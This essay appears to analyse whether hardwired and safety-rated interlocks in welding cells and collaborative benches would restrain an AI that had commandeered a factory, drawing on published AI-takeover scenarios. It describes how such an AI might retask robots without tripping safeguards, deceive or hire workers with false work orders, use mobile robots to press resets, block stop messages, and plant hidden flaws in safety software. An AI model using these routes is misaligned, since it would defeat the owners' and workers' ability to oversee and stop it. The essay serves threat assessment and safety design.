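Workers may defeat more interlocks if someone in authority wants them to. Management tolerated defeated safeguards in nearly 60 percent of the 2004 cases, and operators were expected to defeat them in about 14 percent. In the later survey, safeguards were defeated on 33 percent of machines in companies where managers tolerated this, and on 23 percent where they did not. DGUV attributes the difference to managers' influence. Bad machine design might also explain part of it, because it gives workers a reason to defeat safeguards and managers a reason to tolerate it.

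Even a hardwired gate switch works only if workers refuse orders to disable it, including orders an AI has written in a manager's name. Someone at each cell would have to follow such an order, and in 90 percent of the 2004 cases the change was quick to undo. The surveys have no comparable figures for emergency stops, which neither questionnaire listed as a type of safeguard. Workers have less reason to disable emergency stops, because they don't slow work until someone presses one.

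## Whether interlocks would hold a commandeered factory

Workers who defeat a gate switch still want the machine to do its usual job, but an AI that had commandeered a factory might use the machines for something else. Several writers on AI risk include robots or factories in their accounts of a takeover.

### Where robots come into the takeover arguments

In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, puts cyber attacks near the start of an AI takeover. He argues that people monitor and restrain AI systems with software, so an AI that took over its own servers could remove the restraints while its owners kept receiving good reports. Believing that all was well, people would then build more robots and factories, and the AI systems helping to design them would make sure that AI could control them. Shulman accepts that people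 could still destroy the servers until the AI had machinery that no longer needed humans.

In the first half of the interview, Shulman told Patel that AI could operate existing robots well, but that there are not many of them. He thought the car industry, which builds more than 60 million vehicles a year, could produce a billion human-sized robots a year if it converted. The arithmetic is plausible, since 60 million cars at 1,500 kilograms each weigh as much as a billion 90-kilogram robots. At first, human workers would do the manual work, guided by AI through phones and headsets. A welding cell in a car plant is therefore a fair test case for whether interlocks would limit a commandeered factory.

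In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry more about violence than production. They fear robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run advanced AI, because an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from directing them. Their examples are mostly cars, drones and humanoids, and their count of the world's robots includes mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones but not fixed arms.

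*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note by the research group Forethought, describes a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, raising physical output about tenfold. Robots replace those workers in fully autonomous factories only later. On this account, the first factories under AI direction would be full of people. The note adds that many routes to takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure.

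None of these writers discusses interlocks on fixed robots. Vermeer and colleagues come closest, calling for physical security against anyone who tampers with safety features. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, doesn't mention interlocks either in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he argues that AI could take control of existing robotic infrastructure, such as self-driving cars. These writers may consider interlocks too minor to mention, or may not have thought about them. The three answers that follow are therefore not theirs.

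### Three answers

One answer is that interlocks would limit a commandeered factory because they act physically and software cannot override them. No network message can close a contactor while a pressed button holds its circuit open, or remove a steel stop bolted to a robot's axis. A car plant has hundreds of these safeguards. An AI with every password in the building would still need somebody to walk to the cell and press reset. If it tried to rewrite a safety controller, it might shut down the machines it wanted to use, as the Triton intruders did. Workers can also press an emergency stop without asking permission or knowing what has gone wrong.

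Barez (2026) concludes in *AI robots can go rogue* that robots that run on AI models need a physical emergency brake that works even when the AI fails. He and his colleagues used only text prompts to get a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as places for a bomb, although the robots they tested had refused openly malicious commands. He is writing about robots in homes and hospitals, and doesn't claim that the brake would stop a takeover.

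Interlocks protect people and do not restrict what the robots make. In the welding cell, whether the safety function permits motion depends on the gate, the light curtain, the buttons and perhaps the arm's position and speed, but not on the product. Two programs that move the arm through the same space at the same speed will therefore get the same result at every moment. An AI could change what the factory makes in this way without defeating any interlock, so stronger passwords on the safety controller would not help.

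Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory for the safety of AI-driven robots, similarly argue that existing standards take a mechanical view of safety and aim to prevent collisions with dangerous force. A robot can hand a knife to a toddler, or a welding robot can assemble the wrong product, without hitting anyone.

Interlocks matter only while people are on site and free to act. Gate interlocks and light curtains respond to people, and someone has to press an emergency stop. That person must also know that something is wrong and be willing to stop it. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), a single-author essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people will give AI control of infrastructure because it performs better, and that switching it off will cost more each year. It argues that a shutdown is therefore unlikely, though physically possible.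 Even a brief shutdown met objections in 1931, when the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison after his death. Critics cited the cost and danger, and the country instead dimmed its lights voluntarily for one minute.

MIRI's example concerns a whole country. A single welding cell is easier to stop, because one worker can do it without asking anybody. Stopping all the factories gets harder as their number grows. If an AI ran 1,000 plants and the owners cut the power to 95 percent of them, 50 would keep running.

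How well each answer fits depends on the work being done. Suppose an AI controls the plant network, the PLCs and the robot controllers, but not the safety controller, and tries to switch the welding cell from car bodies to sheet-steel shells for humanoid robots.

### A new program with the same tool

A spot-welding gun pinches overlapping steel sheets between two electrodes and passes a current through them. It can join any thin sheets it can reach from both sides, so if the shells fit the existing clamps, only the program has to change.

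Commandeering the factory causes almost no new safety stops. The worker at the opening still breaks the light curtain with each load of panels. Because the curtain is more than a metre from the robots, each interruption stops them until somebody presses the reset button outside the cell. If the cell makes one shell every two minutes, the worker has to press it 240 times in an eight-hour shift, but that is already part of the job.

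The gate, the emergency stop and the enabling switch never trip, because the new program does not affect them. Zone and speed limits, if the robots have them, do not trip as long as the new program stays within them. The AI would probably keep the clamp rule. Running the arms faster would leave the light curtain too close to them, but that would not trip anything either.

In the version of the cell with a conveyor, one safety function does respond to the product. The muting sensors suspend the light curtain only for something as wide as a car body, and a robot shell might be too narrow. The safety controller would then stop the cell as it would for a person, and someone would have to change the carrier or the muting conditions. A designer could extend this so that a safety function checks the shape of what enters, but muting is meant to recognise people, so any wide enough object would pass.

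In this version, anyone near the cell can cut the power, and the worker at the opening could do so in a second or two. That worker would see unfamiliar panels arrive, but probably also a production order explaining them. The AI cannot override the emergency stop, but the stop only helps if someone objects to the new product and presses it.

The clamps are a greater obstacle than the interlocks. They are made to fit the flanges of a particular car model, and most shells for a robot's chest or thigh would not fit in them.

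### New tools and a new layout

The AI needs new clamps to make many kinds of shell. Replacing two of the four welding guns with grippers would also help, because those robots could then take panels from a rack and the worker at the opening would not be needed.

This job trips the safety functions repeatedly. Opening the gate stops the robots. Before the fitters unbolt a gun, they should lock out the main switch, and while their padlocks are on it the AI can't move anything in the cell. Afterwards, a programmer may stand inside with the robots in manual mode to touch up positions. After each entry, somebody presses reset outside the cell. A long gripper may also run into a zone limit or a steel stop that the welding gun never reached.

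Some plants have already removed part of this obstacle by fitting robots with quick-change couplings at the wrist, which let a robot put its gun on a stand and pick up a gripper without anyone opening the gate. The AI could use whatever tools were on the stand, but somebody would have to bring in any others.

The trade magazine ISHN notes that designers of robotic welding cells have to account for the length of the torch and the reach of the robot. A longer tool can therefore leave the fence and sensors in the wrong places without tripping anything. OSHA lists one technical report on the design of robot tools and another on stations where people load parts by hand. Both give worker-safety guidance to people who redesign a cell, but no device in the cell checks whether anyone has followed it.

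The interlocks also don't detect a change in the factory's purpose. The AI might not need a new safety program, because it could leave the light curtain in place across an opening that nobody uses any more. It would have to change the safety settings only if the new layout exceeded their limits.

The people who can cut the power now include the fitters, the programmer and whoever inspects the finished cell. Four fitters working for three days would put in 96 hours between them, and their padlocks would keep the power off for much of that time. Of the three versions, this one gives people the most control over the AI, since the AI cannot proceed without their work. They might not realise this, because car plants refit their cells for every new model and the job could look routine.

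### Nobody on site

If the fitters finish and go home, nobody is left to open the gate or reach through the light curtain, so neither safeguard stops the robots. The cell runs until the rack is empty or something goes wrong. A rack with panels for 60 shells would last two hours, but an automatic delivery system could refill it.

The example in the previous section assumed ten faults in an eight-hour shift. If faults occur at random at that rate, the probability of a whole shift without one is

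e⁻¹⁰ = 0.000045, or about one in 22,000.

The AI could clear some faults remotely, for instance by reopening a clamp and trying again. If it could clear nine out of ten, the cell would need a person once a shift on average. The probability of an uninterrupted shift would rise to e⁻¹, or 37 percent, and the probability of an uninterrupted day would be e⁻³, or 5 percent. But if ten such cells worked in series, so that a fault in one halted them all, the probability of an uninterrupted shift would fall back to one in 22,000.

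Most of these stoppages would happen even without interlocks, because a bent panel would still jam a clamp. Interlocks add a few more, for example when dirt covers a light curtain lens or the gate switch's two channels give different signals. The robots can't press the reset button because it is out of reach from the danger zone. If the integrator had connected the reset to a PLC output, the AI could trigger it, but a dirty lens would still need cleaning.

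A power interruption would be more serious. Under the de-energisation principle, even a short dip in the grid voltage can stop the robots. When the supply recovers, every cell with a hardwired manual reset stays off until somebody goes to it and presses the reset button. In a plant with 300 such cells and nobody to reset them, a dip lasting a fraction of a second could leave an AI unable to restart any of them.

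Nobody inside can cut the power either, so the owners would have to do it. They could open the plant's main switch if they can reach it, or ask the electricity company to disconnect the site. Standby generators usually cover lighting and computers and could not run a car plant's welding lines. An AI might delay the owners by keeping electronic door locks shut, but they could break in. They would mainly need to know that something was wrong, and a factory that appears to be running a normal night shift gives them little reason to check.

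An AI that also controlled the safety controller could keep the robots in the occupied cell moving with the gate open, which would endanger people but produce few extra shells. In the empty plant, it might be able to clear stops from the gate and the light curtain without anyone going to the cell. Someone would still have to reset the hardwired emergency stop circuit by hand after a power dip.

### The collaborative bench

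The bench robot's speed and force limits would still apply to a new program. They would slow the arm, and might stop it if nobody had entered the weight of the new parts. Someone at the robot would then have to clear the stop, unless the robot accepts that command over the network. The worker can press the emergency stop button on the pendant or unplug the robot.

Fitting a different gripper takes a few minutes, and there is no gate to open. The worker should unplug the robot or switch it off first, but nothing forces them to. The AI can enter the new gripper's weight if that setting is part of the ordinary program. If it is one of the safety settings, the AI needs the password and often a confirmation on the pendant.

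With nobody on site, the robot can still carry housings, but nobody fits the covers or brings more parts. Most protective stops would come from collisions with misplaced parts, because nobody is there to touch the arm. The bench has fewer barriers to retasking than the welding cell, but it can do much less that would make retasking worthwhile.

The table covers both workplaces and assumes, as before, that the AI controls everything except the safety-rated software.

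| Device | New program, same tool | New tools and layout | Nobody on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No software in the path** | | | |
| Hardwired emergency stop in the cell | Works if someone presses it | Works if someone presses it | Nobody to press it, or to reset it after a power dip |
| Main switch with padlock | Open to staff | Holds the power off while fitters work | Owners have to get in |
| Hardwired reset button | Worker presses it after each load | Fitter presses it after each entry | Nobody to press it |
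| Steel stop on an axis | Never touched | Blocks a longer reach | Same as for the program in use |
| Wall plug at the bench | Worker can pull it | Worker can pull it | Nobody to pull it |
| Weight the motors can lift | Unchanged | Limits the new work | Unchanged |
| **Safety-rated software in the path** | | | |
| Gate interlock | Never trips | Stops the robots at every entry | Never trips unless it fails |
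| Light curtain | Trips at each load | Never trips if robots do the loading | Never trips unless dirty or faulty |
| Muting at a conveyor opening | May reject a narrow product | May need new conditions | May reject a narrow product |
| Scanner or mat, where fitted | Trips when a person enters | Trips when a person enters | Never trips unless it fails |
| Enabling switch and slow manual mode | Not in use | Limit work inside the cell | Not in use |
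| Zone and speed limits, where fitted | Quiet inside the old limits | Trip if the work exceeds them | Same as for the program in use |
| Bench speed and force limits | Slow the arm | Slow the arm, may trip on a new load | Slow the arm |
| Bench emergency stop on the pendant | Works if someone presses it | Works if someone presses it | Nobody to press it |
| **Ordinary software only** | | | |
| Clamp, collision and axis rules | AI keeps or rewrites them | AI rewrites them | AI keeps or rewrites them |
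| Reset through a PLC output | AI can trigger it | AI can trigger it | AI can trigger it once the cause has gone |

### Workers who reset and re-tool

The table lists human labour as something the AI lacks, but the AI may be able to get it. Shulman told Patel that an AI could steal money by hacking and hire people over the internet, under false pretences if necessary. He did not think this would pay for an army, but refitting a welding cell costs far less. At 50 dollars an hour, the fitters' 96 hours come to 4,800 dollars, and the new clamps would probably cost more than the labour.

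An AI that controlled the plant's scheduling system might not need to hire anyone, because it could issue a work order. Amodei points out that people already do many things on behalf of others they have never met. In the German surveys, workers defeated safeguards more often where managers tolerated it, and pressing a reset button requires much less of them than defeating a safeguard.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how many people an AI-run industry would need. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots. She compares these workers to the person in an almost fully automated factory who still picks things up and puts them down. Lee thinks the number is closer to tens of millions, because mines, cables and crawl spaces are spread over the world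 and each needs someone nearby for the last one percent of the work. Both can imagine workers with cameras and earpieces doing whatever an AI tells them, though Lee hopes people would not put up with it.

The disagreement matters for interlocks because each of these people could press a stop. An AI might be able to choose, pay or deceive a few thousand workers. Deceiving tens of millions for years would be much harder, because some would notice, and any one of them could halt a cell or an entire plant.

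Deception seems to be the most serious objection to the idea that interlocks would physically limit a commandeered factory. A manual reset stops an AI only if the AI cannot get a person to press the button, and people in an ordinary working factory press it all day. The deception has to last only as long as the AI needs people's help. Fitters have to be deceived for three days, while a worker at the loading opening, who handles every shell, has to be deceived for as long as the cell runs. Replacing that worker with grippers also removes the person best placed to notice the deception.

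Workers who find out can still press the emergency stop, padlock the main switch and refuse to come back. The AI cannot undo any of this through the network, and would have to persuade them or find other workers.

### Robots that serve other cells

Robots could also do the jobs for which the AI needs people. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI planning to do without humans would need robots that can build and run other robots, probably including humanoids that operate machinery made for people. Forethought expects many of the first machines in autonomous factories to be humanoid for the same reason. Most factories have conveyors at hand height, and walkways and stairs that suit human bodies, according to Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*.

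A reset button works whether a finger or a gripper presses it. A mobile robot with adequate hands could load panels, clean a lens, release a latched emergency stop, reset every cell after a power dip and even cut a padlock. Hardwired safeguards have held against the AI because someone must be at the cabinet to change a circuit, and such a robot could go there and do it. Alt and colleagues raise a related worry that robots with access to their own hardware might remove their own guardrails.

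A few of these robots could serve many cells. If each of 100 cells needed ten minutes of help once per 480-minute shift, the visits would total 1,000 minutes, or just over two robots' work.

So the number of robots matters less than what they can do. Cotra puts current production of humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands and agrees that they are not yet very useful. She thinks the main problem is their control software, which AI progress could fix quickly. Lee points to their hands, reliability and repair costs. He argues that a robot makes no economic sense if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. An AI might not care about the cost, but people would still have to do the repairs until robots could repair one another.

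Cutting the power to a building wouldn't immediately stop robots of this kind, because they carry batteries. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down a fleet may require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. In a single factory, the owners could still disconnect the supply and wait for the batteries to run down, as long as they could keep the robots from reconnecting it.

### Fewer hardwired parts

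Physical safeguards would also do less to limit a commandeered factory if fewer cells had them. Since the mid-2000s, standards have let integrators route an emergency stop through a safety controller, and newer products go further. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* describes remote emergency stops and safeguards that use AI to recognise danger. The article acknowledges that AI gives probable answers and so needs a more cautious design than traditional safety systems.

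A remote stop could help the owners of an empty plant, since someone outside could use it. Whether it would work after an intrusion depends on the design. If the robots run only while they receive a signal, blocking the network stops them, so an intruder would have to forge the signal to keep them running. If they run until a stop message arrives, the intruder only has to block that message.

A marketing paper from Intel suggests a safety response that could stop all the robots in a facility after a cybersecurity breach. Unlike the devices in the welding cell, which guard against injury, this interlock would guard against an intruder. But it would depend on software detecting the breach, which an AI that controlled the network would try to prevent.

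Shulman's scenario implies a worse outcome for these protections. If people had wrongly trusted AI systems to write the software for new safety controllers, he would expect it to contain hidden weaknesses from the start. Certification checks for faults and mistakes, so it might not reveal a deliberate flaw. The safety-rated software would then not be separate from the ordinary software in practice.

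The change would take time. If robot cells last 12 years on average and owners replace them at a steady rate, about 40 percent would be new after five years. But an AI that built its own factories would not have to wait, and a factory that people never enter does not need gates or light curtains. The interlocks in existing plants would therefore matter most early in Forethought's sequence, while AI still depended on factories that people had built for themselves.

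### The measures from RAND

Vermeer and colleagues propose several ways to limit what an attacker could do with robots. They wrote their example policies for mobile robots, and some suit a fixed arm poorly.

They suggest limiting the speed, range of motion and torque of some robots so that they do not hurt people or destroy objects. In the welding cell, such limits would slow the AI down without changing what it could make. If each two-minute cycle consists of one minute of movement at up to 2 metres per second and one minute of welding, capping the arms at 250 millimetres per second would lengthen the movement to about eight minutes and the cycle to nine. Output would fall from 30 shells an hour to fewer than seven. The cap would slow the owners' own car production just as much, and an intruder could change it unless it was built into the motors rather than the settings.

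Another proposal is to let mobile robots receive software updates only while they are at rest and connected by wire to an authorised charging station. Fixed robots are already wired to the network that the AI has taken over, so a closer equivalent for them would be to require a person at the robot to turn a key before it accepts a new program. Some controllers can already work this way. In a plant with 500 robots that each got a new program every week, ten minutes per robot would take 83 hours a week, about two full-time jobs. Requiring the key only for changes to safety settings would take much less time, but it would not stop the AI from loading an ordinary program for a new product. Even if every program required the key, a worker who believed the production order was genuine would turn it.

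The paper's argument for specialised designs is the most relevant to retasking, because it concerns what a robot can do rather than who is standing near it. Vermeer and colleagues argue that a robot should have only the hardware and functions its task needs, and that designers should have to justify anything more. An industrial arm is a general machine, and the specialised parts of the welding cell are its guns and clamps. In the first version of the test, those parts were a bigger obstacle to the AI than the interlocks, and in the second they forced it to rely on fitters. Clamps that adjust to any shape and tool stands with many grippers remove some of that protection. Manufacturers buy both so they can change products quickly.

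Vermeer and colleagues accept this trade-off between usefulness and risk, and doubt that any restriction comes without an economic cost. They also argue for acting now, while robot designs are still easy to change. That is true of humanoids, but less so of the millions of fixed arms already in factories, which their owners would have to refit.

In one example that does restrict what robots make, the paper suggests that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials where the benefits do not justify the risk. Such a ban would keep people in the process who could refuse. It would not apply to robot shells, and the paper warns that inspectors would struggle to verify bans across a large number of robots.
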